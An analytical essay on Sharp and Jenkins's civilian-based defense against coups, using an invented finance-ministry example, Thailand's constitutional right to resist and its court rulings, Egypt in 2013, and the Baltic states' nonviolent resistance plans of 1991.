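If the coup has not collapsed after a few weeks, Sharp and Jenkins advise shifting to selective resistance at a few crucial points. This resistance aims to deny the new rulers anything they want beyond power itself and to keep courts, schools, unions and churches independent. Workers might keep producing food but delay exports that the regime profits from. Clergy might hold normal services but preach against helping the dictators.

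Sharp would choose the points at which to resist by asking what the rulers most want, where they are weakest, what would keep them from controlling the state and independent institutions, what the defenders do best, and which issues will make people angry enough to resist. The main burden should move from one group to another so that no group becomes exhausted. Total non-cooperation could return for a day after a massacre, or for longer near the end as a final blow. In the worst periods, resistance may shrink to individuals and tiny groups, or to preserving a language and customs.

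One of his best examples is again the Norwegian teachers, whose story he gathered during three trips to Norway and told in *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*. They kept Nazi teaching out of most classrooms but did not end the occupation, which lasted until Germany lost the war. Hetland and colleagues add that the teachers had an easier task than the police. Josef Terboven, the German ruler of Norway, thought schools unimportant and left them largely to the incompetent local Nazi party, but he cared a great deal about the police and controlled them closely.

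For selective resistance, Sharp tells defenders to block what the rulers want most, but the rulers will also use the most force to get it. Refusal may succeed more easily on points of secondary importance, where it protects part of society without threatening the regime.

### Example: a finance ministry

The following invented example applies the program to a finance ministry. The permanent secretary is its most senior civil servant.

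| Day | Coup leaders | Ministry staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soldiers occupy the building and arrest the minister. A colonel appoints a replacement. | The permanent secretary announces that the ministry recognizes only the lawful government. Regional offices treat the appointment as a trigger and refuse the new minister's orders without waiting for a call. |
| 2 | The new minister orders a bonus for troops in the capital. | Payments staff reply that he is not an authorized signatory. They send out pensions and hospital wages as usual. |
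| 3 | Soldiers arrest the permanent secretary and lock out two departments. | The next official on a prepared list takes over. The locked-out staff work from a regional tax office. |
| 4 | The colonel threatens to dismiss anyone who disobeys. | Some staff still refuse openly. Others misfile papers and work slowly. At noon, everyone joins a one-hour stoppage called by the lawful government. |
| 5 | The colonel brings in retired officials to run the payments system. | Staff refuse to explain the system or hand over passwords. |
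| 6 | Soldiers arrest ten department heads and stand guard over the rest of the staff. | The remaining staff go on strike or into hiding. |
| 22 | The coup leaders still hold the capital. | Staff return to collect taxes and pay pensions and wages. They refuse to pay the bonus, freeze resisters' bank accounts or fund an assembly chosen by the junta. |

The hardest question on the second day is whether to pay the army's ordinary wages. The existing budget requires it, and stopping the payments would punish loyal units and give them a grievance. But some of that money goes to the soldiers in the lobby. Sharp and Jenkins tell officials to keep applying existing law and to refuse all financial relations with the coup leaders, but here officials cannot do both.

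On day 22, the staff face a different difficulty, because the taxes they collect for pensions can also pay for the bonus if the colonel finds someone willing to transfer the money. Officials in Norway's Ministry of Justice had a similar problem. In the autumn of 1940 they agreed on a common position, and most of those outside the Nazi party refused to handle political cases. This kept them out of the worst work but left the cases to colleagues who belonged to the party.

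Even that resistance depended on who was in charge. In the Ministry of the Police, several senior officials joined the party and the staff did not adopt a common position. In the Ministry of Supplies, strong collective resistance survived after February 1942 only in offices that still had their original heads. The staff of the invented ministry would therefore find it much harder to keep resisting on day 22 if the colonel had replaced the ten department heads he arrested on day 6.

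## What must be prepared in advance, and who decides that a coup has begun?

An official who refuses a coup leader's order runs less risk if the law already requires the refusal and colleagues have practiced it. Sharp and Jenkins end their manual with two lists of preparations, one for governments and one for everyone else. They aim most of the fifteen government measures at the people whose help plotters would need, because they do not expect a ban on coups to stop the plotters themselves. People who are willing to kill a president are also willing to break a law, and many countries with such bans have had coups.

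| Who or what the measures concern | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| All citizens | Amend the constitution so that nobody has the right to accept a coup group as the government, and everybody has a duty to refuse it obedience and cooperation |
| Civil servants | Require staff at every level to apply only pre-coup law for as long as they can, and then to strike or disappear |
| Police and soldiers | Have them pledge, perhaps in the induction oath, to refuse any part in a coup. Require police to help the resistance where feasible, and soldiers to refuse to repress it |
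| Media and transport workers | Oblige them to reject censorship, withhold the coup leaders' announcements and make transport unusable to them |
| Banks, businesses and unions | Forbid all financial relations with the coup leaders |
| Foreign governments and the United Nations | Ask them in advance to recognize only the constitutional government |
| Succession and recovery | Plan who takes over if the coup group arrests or kills officials, and how normal government resumes afterwards |
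| Education | Urge schools and associations to teach people how and why to refuse |
| Penalties | Set punishments, bar participants from government jobs and take away any money they made from the coup |

The first measure makes resistance a duty as well as a right. The right protects a clerk who refuses a colonel's orders, and the duty adds penalties for obeying them. These penalties give the clerk another reason to refuse, and the clerk can tell the colonel that the law leaves no choice.

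But a duty is fair only if people can tell when it applies. An official who mistakes a lawful emergency for a coup, or a coup for a lawful emergency, will either disobey a legitimate government or help to overthrow it. None of the fifteen measures specifies who decides whether a coup has begun.

The request to foreign governments is probably the weakest measure, since they will decide according to their interests at the time. Sharp and Jenkins think foreign condemnation is unlikely to deter determined plotters, and note that the United States has helped instigate several coups. The plan for recovery is more valuable than it looks because it would bar any other group from imposing its own rule during the transition, including a general who defeats a coup and then refuses to give up power.

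### Preparations outside government

Governments have done little of this preparation. Brian Martin suggests in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace that this is probably because citizens who know how to resist a usurper can use the same skills against an unpopular policy. A government that may one day want to exceed its powers has even less reason to teach these skills.

Sharp and Jenkins want unions, churches, parties, schools and professional bodies to prepare to resist a coup whether or not the government helps. Each would teach its own members, and broadcasters could show documentaries and dramas about earlier resistance. Printers and radio technicians would plan how to claim mechanical failure when the coup leaders want something published. Organizations would also have to watch for coup supporters trying to take over a union's leadership or set up a rival union to replace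 it.

The manual recommends using phones and email for as long as they work. For when they stop working, it proposes hiding broadcasting equipment, stockpiling printing supplies, and arranging in advance to use a station or press in a friendly country.

It also proposes drills in which people practice resisting an imaginary coup. These could take place in one office or factory, or across a whole country. A drill in a tax office might reveal, for example, that only the director knows the password to the backup payroll. If officers and officials decide what to do partly by watching one another, drills are also useful because participants see who else turned up.

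Sharp and Jenkins want people with differing political views to support the policy. They accept that the government under attack may be corrupt or incompetent, but argue that a coup would most likely bring something worse and would set a dangerous precedent. This is a lot to ask of opposition party members, who would be promising to risk prison for ministers they have spent years trying to remove.

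### Can known preparation deter a coup?

Sharp and Jenkins hope that a prepared country would seldom have to use its plans. Plotters who expect a very hard struggle at best, and a humiliating defeat at worst, may never try. The same prospect might keep a president within constitutional limits. The argument relies on political scientist Steven David's claim that people attempting a coup must be able to assume minimal resistance from the bureaucracy and the public after seizing power.

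Preparation can deter plotters only if they know about it and believe it will work. A government can publish its laws and hold drills publicly while keeping the locations of spare transmitters secret. But publicity also helps plotters learn whom to arrest first and which triggers to avoid. Deterrence could change the form coups take as well as their number, because a country that is hard to seize by military force may still be vulnerable to a leader who seizes power by decree.

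The claim is plausible but very hard to test. A coup that nobody attempts usually leaves no record, and the countries best able to prepare, such as Norway, have other reasons for not having coups. Thailand is a reason for caution about David's premise. Its people were highly mobilized before the 2014 coup, but many of the protesters wanted the government removed.

### Thailand's right to resist

Thailand adopted a weaker version of the first measure. Sharp testified to a parliamentary committee there in 1992, and Article 65 of the 1997 constitution gave everyone "the right to resist peacefully" any attempt to take power by unconstitutional means. Sharp and Jenkins considered this a major step, but warned that it needed further laws and organized preparation to be effective.

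On September 19, 2006, the army overthrew Thaksin Shinawatra, the elected prime minister. An interim constitution replaced the one containing Article 65 and exempted the coup's leaders, and those who acted on their orders, from all liability. The 2007 constitution restored the right to resist in Section 69, in nearly the same words. On May 22, 2014, the army seized power again and abolished that constitution. The new junta declared all its orders lawful and final and gave itself another amnesty. According to I-CONnect's *Developments in Thai Constitutional Law*, the interim charter also barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing what the junta did.

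The right did not protect people who resisted peacefully. The day after the 2014 coup, Apichat Pongsawat, a recent law graduate, stood in a Bangkok crowd holding a sheet of paper that rejected illegitimate power. Tyrell Haberkorn's *Dictatorship on Trial* follows his case. Soldiers held him incommunicado on a military base, and he fought the charges for four and a half years. The courts found him guilty even though the junta had by then revoked the order he had broken. NDTV's *Thai Court Sentences First Anti-Coup Protester Under Junta Rule* (2014) reports that another protester, Weerayuth Kongkanathan, received a one-month suspended sentence in July 2014, the first conviction under the junta's ban on political gatherings.

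The junta also summoned at least 1,320 people for what it called "attitude adjustment", and prosecutors charged at least 14 for refusing to report. One of them, the law professor Worachet Pakeerut, won his case. Bangprapa (2020), in *Scholar sees chance to sue NCPO*, reports that the Constitutional Court struck down the summons orders in December 2020, more than six years after the coup.

On the coup's first anniversary, fifteen activists from a group called Resistant Citizen filed a criminal complaint accusing the junta's five members of rebellion and treason. According to Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, the Supreme Court dismissed it in 2018. The judges reasoned that the junta controlled the machinery of the state, and that the court had to enforce the law as written or the state would suffer. They said that whether the junta had obtained power legitimately was "another issue to be discussed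 elsewhere".

The ruling had old precedents. After a coup in 1947, the new minister of commerce dismissed his ministry's permanent secretary, Thongyen Leelamien. Thongyen sued, arguing that the minister held office under an illegal constitution. In 1953 the Supreme Court ruled against him and made him pay the other side's legal fees. The court reasoned that the junta had succeeded in taking power and could therefore make law. Haberkorn counts thirteen successful coups in Thailand since 1932, nearly all followed by an amnesty. A Thai official who refuses to serve a coup therefore has good reason to doubt that the law will ever support the refusal.

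Article 20(4) of Germany's Basic Law is the best-known comparable clause. It gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, "if no other remedy is available". Parliament added it in 1968 along with new emergency powers, partly to reassure people who feared a government would abuse those powers. Unlike the Thai clause, it does not require resistance to be peaceful.

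No coup has tested Article 20(4). It would be most useful after a failed coup, when a court might have to decide whether an official who had destroyed files deserved punishment. If the coup succeeded, the official would face judges who served the new rulers. The last-resort condition is also a problem in a self-coup, because the leader can say that another remedy exists as long as the courts are open, and by the time they have closed, he may have consolidated his power.

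Thai politicians have since looked for protection that does not depend on the constitution. In 2024 a defense ministry working group proposed letting the prime minister, with the cabinet's approval, suspend officers who were plotting a coup. The proposal does not rely on the constitution because coup leaders tend to tear up its clauses, according to Bangkok Post's *Anti-coup safeguard may become law*. A bill from the governing Pheu Thai party would also have let soldiers refuse orders to join a coup without being prosecuted under military law, according to Globe's *Pheu Thai proposes anti-coup bill to restrict military's power*. Bangkok Post's *Anutin says no to coup bill* reports that Anutin Charnvirakul, who led another party, doubted that such a bill would prevent a coup.

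A power to suspend officers has one advantage over a right to resist, which is that a government can use it before troops move. But a prime minister planning a self-coup could also use it to suspend the officers most likely to disobey him and accuse them of plotting a coup.

### Who decides when the leader is the attacker?

A leader who carries out a self-coup usually has a legal argument. He might cite a riot, invoke an emergency article of the constitution, produce an opinion from the attorney general, and promise that the emergency will end in thirty days. He commands the army and probably appointed the head of the agency that would announce a national emergency. If the law leaves it to the president to declare that a coup has begun, he can use that power to accuse his opponents.

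Triggers fixed in advance avoid this problem because nobody has to declare that a coup has begun. A trigger for a self-coup must be unmistakable, and it must be something a leader has no lawful reason to do, such as staying in office after his term has ended. Restrictions on speech make a poor trigger because people can argue about them for months. Even a clear trigger can set off resistance when there is no coup. This would happen if a government postponed an election after an earthquake, unless the rule made an exception for delays that most opposition legislators had approved.

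Unlike a trigger, courts can weigh circumstances. The legal scholar Tayyab Mahmud, whose work Haberkorn discusses, lists four choices for judges after a coup: they can validate it, declare it unconstitutional, resign, or rule that the question lies outside their jurisdiction. Thai courts have always chosen the first, but Mahmud thinks only the last is just. Declining jurisdiction may protect the judges' integrity, but it leaves officials with no guidance on whom to obey.

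Thai courts have been bolder against elected politicians. Section 68 of the 2007 constitution let people ask the Constitutional Court to stop an attempt to overthrow the system of government or take power unconstitutionally. In 2012 opponents of the government used it against a plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. The Constitutional Court of Thailand's *Summary of Constitutional Court Ruling No. 18-22/2555* (2012) records that the judges let citizens petition them directly, without waiting for the attorney-general, but dismissed the petitions as predictions about things that had not happened. The judges also held that they could act only while an attempt was still in progress, because an order made afterwards would be unenforceable. This is realistic, but it means the court can act only on a forecast.

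The court used this power the next year, in November 2013, when it ruled that a constitutional amendment to make the Senate fully elected broke Section 68, according to Bangkok Post's *1 November 2013*. In January 2014 it reached a similar conclusion about an amendment that reduced the number of treaties needing parliament's approval, in a case against 381 members of parliament, including its president and vice-president. The Constitutional Court of Thailand's *Summary of Constitutional Court Ruling No. 1/2557* (2014) lists real faults in the procedure, such as a debate cut short and a deadline that left members one day to propose changes. These faults were grounds for striking down the amendment, but the majority also held that passing it was an attempt to acquire power unconstitutionally, which put a dispute over treaties in the same legal category as a coup.

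A month later, the court rejected a petition against the leaders of protests that had obstructed a general election. JURIST's *Thailand constitutional court rejects bid to annul election* (2014) reports that the court found the demonstrations lawful under the right to protest. The equivalent clause in the 2017 constitution is Article 49. Justice in Translation (2024) describes a 2021 ruling under that article that peaceful calls to reform the monarchy amounted to an attempt at overthrow. Politicians still face such petitions, but in November 2025 the court unanimously rejected one that treated an agreement between two party leaders as a plot, according to The Nation's *Constitutional Court rejects petition accusing Anutin and Natthaphong of using MOA* (2025).

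Parliaments have a better claim than courts to speak for the public, and they can act faster. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, legislators got past soldiers and police and voted it down within about three hours. A parliament is much less useful when the leader's party controls it or when it is not sitting. Thailand had no lower house when the army took over in May 2014, because the prime minister had dissolved it for an election that the Constitutional Court later annulled.

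The leader does not appoint independent associations, and they can call on their own members to act. But nobody elected them to judge a constitutional dispute, and they may be as partisan as the parties. Their verdict is most persuasive when associations that usually oppose each other agree, as when a union federation and an employers' federation both call a decree illegal.

Requiring several bodies to agree reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real coup. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a supreme court, a parliament and a council of associations decide independently, and that each has a 70 percent chance of denouncing a real self-coup and a 10 percent chance of wrongly denouncing a lawful emergency.

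| Rule for calling resistance | Real self-coups denounced | Lawful emergencies wrongly denounced |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body is enough | 97 percent | 27 percent |
| Two of the three must agree | 78 percent | 3 percent |
| All three must agree | 34 percent | 0.1 percent |

Requiring two of the three bodies (the court, the parliament and the associations) to agree that a coup has begun looks like the best rule, but the result depends heavily on their independence from each other. If the president's party has filled both the court and the parliament, those two will vote together, and the associations can never reach a majority on their own.

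A plan could therefore require more agreement for more disruptive actions. A denunciation by one body, or one listed trigger, might be enough for officials to demand written legal authority for unusual orders and to keep applying existing law, since these steps do little harm if the alarm is false. Closing the ports or refusing all obedience would require denunciations by two bodies, or an unmistakable trigger such as soldiers at the doors of parliament.

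### When mass campaigns help an army take power

Egypt in 2013 shows how hard these judgments are. Mohamed Morsi won the presidency in June 2012 with just under 52 percent of the vote. That November he issued a decree barring the courts from reviewing his decisions. Opponents called this a coup, and he withdrew most of the decree the next month. In the spring of 2013 a campaign called Tamarod ("rebellion") collected signatures for an early presidential election, claiming 22 million, and enormous crowds demonstrated on June 30. The army commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, gave politicians 48 hours to settle the crisis. On July 3 he removed Morsi and suspended the constitution, and many of the demonstrators cheered.

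Morsi's November decree would have met any sensible trigger for protecting the courts, and Egyptians had good grounds to refuse to comply with it. A petition for an early election was also legitimate. But the army's takeover was a coup by any ordinary definition, and a public committed to resisting coups would have had to oppose Sisi on the day he gave many of them what they wanted. Six weeks later, the security forces broke up a sit-in by Morsi's supporters at Rabaa Square in Cairo, killing at least 817 people by Human Rights Watch's count. Sisi became president the following year.

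In Thailand, the campaign itself aimed to replace an elected government with an unelected one. The People's Democratic Reform Council (PDRC), led by former deputy prime minister Suthep Thaugsuban, began protesting in late 2013 against Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra, Thaksin's sister. E-International Relations' *Protesters in Thailand Try a Civilian Coup D'état* describes methods similar to Sharp's. Protesters occupied road junctions, closed government offices and asked officials, police and soldiers to withdraw their loyalty. Up to 500,000 people took part at the start. Protesters also blocked candidate registration and ballot delivery, and about 11 percent of polling stations did not operate in the February 2014 election. The council wanted an appointed "people's council" in place of the elected house.

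Suthep appealed to popular sovereignty. According to Khaosod English's *Suthep To Seek Royal Approval For His 'People Coup'* (2014), he told supporters in April that they would "occupy Thailand" so that power would belong to the people, and that he would then become the sovereign. The army took power the following month, but Suthep did not get that role.

The PDRC's campaign probably does not count as nonviolent. Shootings and bombings had killed 22 people by early March, protesters assaulted some voters, and hundreds of armed bodyguards protected the leaders. Cultural Anthropology's *Article 17, a Totalitarian Movement, and a Military Dictatorship* calls it a violent movement "masquerading as civil disobedience". Strict nonviolent discipline would have ruled out the worst of this but still allowed the occupations, the appeals to officials to defect and the refusal to let an election finish.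 Those tactics did most to leave the country without a working government. The army might have acted anyway, as it had in 2006, but the deadlock gave it a reason it could present to the public.

A plan against coups can guard against this kind of misuse by restricting what resisters ask for. They may ask soldiers to disobey an unlawful order, but not to choose the next government. They may demand the return of the constitution and a prompt election, but not a council of their own friends. Sharp and Jenkins's plan for recovery after a coup lets no other group impose its own rule, so it would have ruled out both Suthep's council and Sisi's takeover.

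### Should civilian defense replace the army?

In *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020), the philosopher Ned Dobos goes beyond preparing civilians to resist the army and asks whether democracies should keep armies at all. *Deconstructing Nonviolence and the War-Machine*, by the political theorist Christopher Finlay, sets out Dobos's argument. Its premises are that people have as much reason, or nearly as much, to fear tyranny by their own army as by a foreign one, and that civil resistance is about as effective as an army against invasion and occupation. If so, a country that relied on trained civilians instead of an army would be about as safe from foreigners and would no longer face a coup by its own soldiers. Dobos adds that the training would make people better citizens by teaching them to take part in politics between elections. He concludes that states ought to consider the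 change, but not that every state should make it at once.

Finlay replies that the second premise weakens the case for abolition. If trained civilians can defeat a foreign army, they can presumably defeat their own, so a country that trains them can keep its army with less risk of a coup. Disbanding an army is also dangerous because, among other dangers, officers might stage a coup to prevent it. The reply is strong, and it supports Sharp's suggestion that countries keep their forces for foreign enemies while preparing civilians against coups. Abolition would not remove every possible attacker, since the police or a party militia can also stage a coup.

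Finlay's second objection applies to civilian-based defense even where the army stays. He distinguishes persuasion from what he calls "unarmed force". Richard Gregg, an American follower of Gandhi, thought nonviolent action should change an opponent's mind. Sharp thought this rarely happens, and relied more on strikes and refusals that stop opponents from doing what they want. Finlay argues that this is coercion, even if nobody gets hurt, and that fascists can use it as well as democrats. Sharp had written that the weapons of civilian-based defense cannot generally serve repression. Finlay answers that they can still bring a repressive government to power.

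Finlay's example is the attempt to overturn the American presidential election of 2020. In the weeks before the riot at the Capitol on January 6, 2021, Donald Trump's supporters used mostly unarmed methods. They stood over vote counters, protested outside officials' homes, and pressed state officials to refuse to certify results. Finlay argues that if enough officials had withdrawn their cooperation, the result could have been a bloodless coup. He attributes the attempt's failure to officials who believed in the electoral system and followed its rules, even when they had wanted Trump to win. He cites a contrasting view from Stephen Zunes, who thinks the threat of mass civil resistance deterred officials from giving in.

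Finlay is right that the methods work for either side. But the officials he praises kept applying existing law and refused improper orders, as Sharp and Jenkins ask civil servants to do. His example is therefore a reason to train officials to tell lawful instructions from unlawful ones, rather than to treat every refusal as democratic. Finlay would rather that democracies cultivate citizens' commitment to their institutions than invest in civilian defense. He would allow nonviolent coercion under rules like those of just war theory, which limit when people may use force, for what ends and with what restraint.

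Withholding the methods from the public would not stop movements like the PDRC from using them, since the PDRC held mass protests in Bangkok without an official program. It would be more likely to deprive election clerks, police officers and payroll staff of training, and these are the people such a movement asks to change sides.

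## What did the Baltic states plan in 1991?

The Baltic governments had to prepare officials and citizens to refuse cooperation while Soviet troops were already stationed in their cities. The Soviet Union had annexed Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia in 1940. In early 1990, voters in all three countries elected pro-independence parliaments. Lithuania's parliament, the Supreme Council, declared independence outright on March 11, while Latvia and Estonia announced a transition to it. Moscow rejected all three declarations. An attack on these governments was likely to combine a coup with an occupation. Local Communists would proclaim a new government, and Soviet soldiers or the Black Berets, special police units that answered to Moscow, would install it.

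Lithuanians had already seen officials refuse to work for replacements imposed by Moscow. On March 30, 1990, Soviet troops occupied the office of the prosecutor-general, who supported independence, and Moscow sent its own prosecutors. Grazina Miniotaite writes in *Nonviolent Resistance in Lithuania* that 95 percent of the staff stayed loyal to their old chief and his office kept working, while the newcomers were isolated and achieved little. Miniotaite is a sympathetic insider who later headed a government commission on civil resistance, and her book was published by the Albert Einstein Institution, which Sharp founded.

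### January 1991 in Vilnius

On December 22, 1990, members of parliament, local councillors and activists of Sajudis, Lithuania's independence movement, approved eighteen instructions under the title "Republic in Danger!" If the Soviet Union used force, people were to obey only Lithuanian law, boycott the occupiers' referendums, protect archives, record crimes and keep working to prevent hunger. Local councils were to prepare plans for "X" day. The resistance in January 1991 was therefore at least partly planned, though three weeks left little time to prepare local plans.

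On January 7 the prime minister raised basic food prices by 320 percent. Pro-Moscow demonstrators tried to force their way into parliament the next day, and the cabinet resigned. Soviet paratroopers were already on their way, officially to look for draft evaders. Vytautas Landsbergis, the chairman of the Supreme Council, asked people over the radio to come and help their government. They came from all over Lithuania and kept watch in shifts at parliament, the television tower and other sites. Unarmed police joined them, and national television showed the film *Gandhi*.

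On January 11, local Communists and Soviet officers announced a National Salvation Committee, and troops took the press center, wounding seven people. At about 2 a.m. on January 13, paratroopers in armored vehicles attacked the television tower, where between 7,000 and 9,000 people had gathered. Miniotaite counts thirteen civilians and one KGB officer dead, and 702 wounded. Cameras broadcast the attack until the troops took the tower. Soon after five o'clock, technicians had parliament's radio back on the air through a transmitter near Kaunas, Lithuania's second-largest city.

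People expected the troops to attack parliament next, but no attack came. Landsbergis asked the crowd outside to move aside because "we need live witnesses, not more victims", but people stayed. They had built tank barriers with machinery from a construction site, and guards inside had sticks and old hunting rifles. At four in the morning, parliament passed a law that would let a government in exile take over if members could no longer meet freely.

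Troops attacked the tower but not the parliament, although crowds stood at both, so the crowds' presence alone cannot explain the difference. The soldiers at the tower obeyed their orders. The most likely explanation is that much of the world had seen the attack by dawn, so a second massacre would have done Moscow more harm. Miniotaite thinks the crowd's determination was an important deterrent, but acknowledges that she did not have access to the Soviet records that might settle the question.

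### How Lithuania turned refusal into policy

Audrius Butkevicius, a young physician, ran Lithuania's new Department of National Defense. Miniotaite writes that Butkevicius had Sharp's *Civilian-Based Defense* translated at the end of 1990, and that his staff and Sajudis activists studied it. He also photocopied the English manuscript for democratic leaders elsewhere in the Soviet Union. In *Einstein Institute Delegation Discusses Civilian-Based Defense With Lithuanian Officials*, Jenkins (1991) described the translation as still in progress in spring 1991, so it may not have been finished by the end of 1990.

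On February 20 Butkevicius signed a decree creating a Commission of Psychological Defence and Civilian Resistance to counter Soviet violence and disinformation. Miniotaite, its head, had eight days to produce a program and until March 12 to write instructions on nonviolent resistance for the department's staff and the Volunteers, a new national guard. She was also to plan opinion research with Vilnius University and work on programs to integrate eastern Lithuania, where many Poles lived.

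The Supreme Council adopted its own resolution on February 28. It declared any government the Soviet Union set up in Lithuania illegal and its orders invalid. The resolution obliged officials not to cooperate with the occupiers, but only asked citizens to join in. It named nonviolent resistance and "political and social noncooperation as the primary means of struggle". But another clause gave citizens the right to defend themselves, other people and Lithuanian property by "all available methods and means".

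The resolution also said that political resistance would begin when somebody forcibly stopped the Supreme Council from governing, and that a provisional defense agency would announce organized resistance if it was needed. This signal was unmistakable, but it came late. Landsbergis described Lithuania's situation as a "creeping occupation". The Black Berets raided customs posts, attacked police patrols and, on June 26, seized the Vilnius telephone center. These actions did not trigger the plan because parliament could still meet.

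Meanwhile, the Volunteers' training drew on translated accounts of nonviolent struggles in Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines and Poland, and television programs taught the public the basic methods. The defense department also published a Russian-language newspaper and distributed it among Soviet soldiers.

Sharp visited Vilnius from April 24 to May 1 with Jenkins and their colleague Peter Ackerman. The resolution was already two months old, so his influence on it must have come through his writing. Jenkins says their hosts invited them to discuss research, not to advise on the independence struggle, though in practice the two were hard to separate. In the barricaded parliament building, someone asked whether civilians could resist without violence while security forces put up a limited armed defense. Sharp urged caution, repeating his usual argument that soldiers under fire seldom question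 their orders. He also warned that fighting could increase civilian casualties and lose Lithuania foreign support.

His hosts had other problems that the theory did not solve. They said the Soviets had armed some local opponents of independence, and asked whether police could use lethal force against such groups while everyone else stayed nonviolent. They also feared another fuel blockade like Moscow's in 1990, since 97 percent of their fuel came from the Soviet Union.

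### The orders of August 19

When hard-line Soviet leaders tried to depose President Mikhail Gorbachev, Butkevicius ordered his armed services to defend parliament and the government with weapons. If Soviet forces occupied the buildings anyway, the same services were to organize nonviolent resistance throughout the country.

The plan called for armed defense to end before civilian resistance began. But the government had also asked people to gather at parliament, so an attack would have caught an unarmed crowd between Soviet troops and armed guards. Sharp had warned against this combination. Miniotaite suggests that the armed clause was a reaction to July 31, when Black Berets killed seven border guards at Medininkai. That can only be part of the explanation, because Jenkins had already reported in the spring that the Volunteers were to defend official buildings, with their lives if necessary.

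The next day the Supreme Council called for an indefinite political strike if it and the government could no longer function. It asked people in health care, communications, power, food production, trade and transport to keep supplying the public. These exemptions addressed Sharp's worry that a society might starve itself, but they would also have left the occupiers with electricity and trains.

Soviet forces seized the radio and television center in Kaunas and blockaded the port of Klaipeda. Shortly after 11 p.m. on August 19, about eighty tanks took up positions near parliament, then left after about twenty minutes. The Supreme Council stayed in session throughout, so the conditions for the strike and for nationwide resistance never arose. The coup in Moscow collapsed within days.

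### Latvia's plans

Latvians had a plan before the January attacks. On December 11, 1990, the Popular Front, the main independence movement, published an appeal for "Hour X", the moment when Moscow might impose direct rule. Eglitis (1993), in *Nonviolent Action in the Liberation of Latvia*, also published by the Albert Einstein Institution, calls the appeal the first Latvian plan for national defense by nonviolent means.

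The appeal told people to obey only Latvian law, return their military identity cards, boycott elections and document crimes. Workers could paralyze production by following Soviet labor rules exactly, since the rules were so impractical that factories normally ignored them. Before Hour X, the Front's branches were to name reserve leaders, disperse their money, copiers and paper, and set up a communications system. On January 9, another group, the National Independence Movement, also urged people to take down street signs and pretend not to understand Russian.

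After the killings in Vilnius, more than 500,000 people rallied in Riga on January 13, and many stayed to build barricades. Odisejs Kostanda, a member of parliament, had planned the defense of the old city with activists and former army officers. The defense looked rather military, with a commander for each barricade and some barricades built to be easy to set on fire. Defenders received about a thousand copies of a written instruction to use unarmed self-defense, cover a tank driver's window with a rag, and pass captured weapons to the rear. Women, children and older men were to take shelter if tanks attacked.

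The army did not attack, but the Black Berets shot and killed a driver on January 16. Four days later they stormed the Interior Ministry, killing two policemen and two civilians and fatally wounding another person. Armed police loyal to Latvia then joined civilians behind concrete walls.

On June 20 the Latvian parliament voted to create a Nonviolent Defense Center. Officials and volunteers had studied Sharp's book, one of the few available on the subject, and Eglitis says they applied its concepts directly. In July and August activists at the center wrote *The Basic Principles of Nonviolent Defense*, which divided an attack into three stages and gave advice for each.

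| Stage | State institutions | Organizations and private firms | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours and days | Ignore the usurpers' orders, hide or destroy important records, help organize a general strike | Help block roads and airports, feed the defenders, refuse food to the attackers | Join protests, photograph events, appeal to soldiers, take down signposts |
| After the attackers hold key buildings | Apply only pre-coup law, and leave any office that can no longer avoid serving the usurpers | Hide people in danger, publish collaborators' names, go underground if necessary | Refuse jobs with the regime, shun collaborators but let them know they can still change sides |
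| Long occupation | Make deliberate "errors" and cite contradictory orders as an excuse | Publish in secret, run underground schools, meet through cultural and sporting events | Put up flags and slogans, disrupt production without endangering anyone |

The document forbade any "coalition" government that mixed elected members with the usurpers' nominees, an arrangement the Communists had hoped to use in January. It estimated that victory would take between a few months and three years. It told armed units to avoid stronger forces and retreat if attacked, but also to save their weapons for a later "reinforced struggle", so it did not rule out fighting.

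Hardly anyone could have read the plan in time, because the center began photocopying it only on August 19, after the coup had started, and distributed just over 2,000 copies. It finished the advice to individuals during the coup. The opening measures, which drew on January's barricades, were also out of date. Soviet troops blocked the main roads into Riga early on August 19, so Latvia's leaders told people to protect their own towns and villages instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Rising Tide of Soviet Protest* (1991) reported that soldiers had taken Latvia's broadcast studios and central telephone exchange.

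The instructions that did reach people were shorter. On August 19, parliament told local governments to have no contact with Soviet military officials or the KGB and to treat the coup committee's decrees as void. The next day, the Popular Front's leader read an updated version of the Hour X appeal on the radio. The coup failed before anyone could see how well officials would follow either instruction.

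### Estonia

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Singing Revolution* reports that all three Baltic governments organized civilian-based defense programs during the January attacks, and that these programs soon grew into defense ministries. It does not detail what people were supposed to do under Estonia's program. Estonia had less occasion to use its program that winter because Lithuania and Latvia were Moscow's main targets. Country Studies' *The Pursuit of Independence, 1985-91* recounts that attackers generally thought to be Black Berets raided Estonia's border posts in the summer.

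During the August coup, a column of more than a hundred light armored vehicles and trucks reportedly headed for Tallinn, Estonia's capital. Estonians surrounded radio and television stations, including the Tallinn broadcast tower. According to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Estonia's Singing Revolution (1986-1991)* (2016), they impeded the troops' efforts to seize the stations.

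Estonia's 1990 declaration had been a compromise between moderates and the more radical Estonian Congress, a body that activists had built outside the Soviet system. Estonia's politicians used the crisis to go further. The Congress and the official parliament together repudiated Soviet law and declared Estonia an independent state. While Lithuania and Latvia had instructed officials to refuse a usurper's orders, Estonia's declaration denied that the Soviet state had any right to give orders, whoever ran it.

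### How much support did the governments have?

Many residents of the Baltic states were not Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian, and Moscow hoped to use their discontent. Non-Latvians made up 48 percent of Latvia's population, non-Estonians 39 percent of Estonia's, and non-Lithuanians about 20 percent of Lithuania's. A survey in Lithuania on January 14, 1991, the day after the killings, found that support for the declaration of independence had grown sharply among Russians since the previous summer.

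| Group in Lithuania | Approved, mid-1990 | Approved, January 14, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanians | 94 percent | 98 percent |
| Russians | 47 percent | 75 percent |
| Poles | 54 percent | 66 percent |

Miniotaite treats the rise as evidence that the violence backfired. That is plausible, but the surveys were six months apart, and people may have answered differently while they were still shocked.

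In Lithuania's plebiscite of February 9, 90.5 percent of those who voted favored an independent democratic republic, on a turnout of 84.5 percent. That is about 76 percent of eligible voters, rather than the "more than ninety percent" that Jenkins reported. By one estimate, at most 28 percent of Russian and Polish speakers voted against it.

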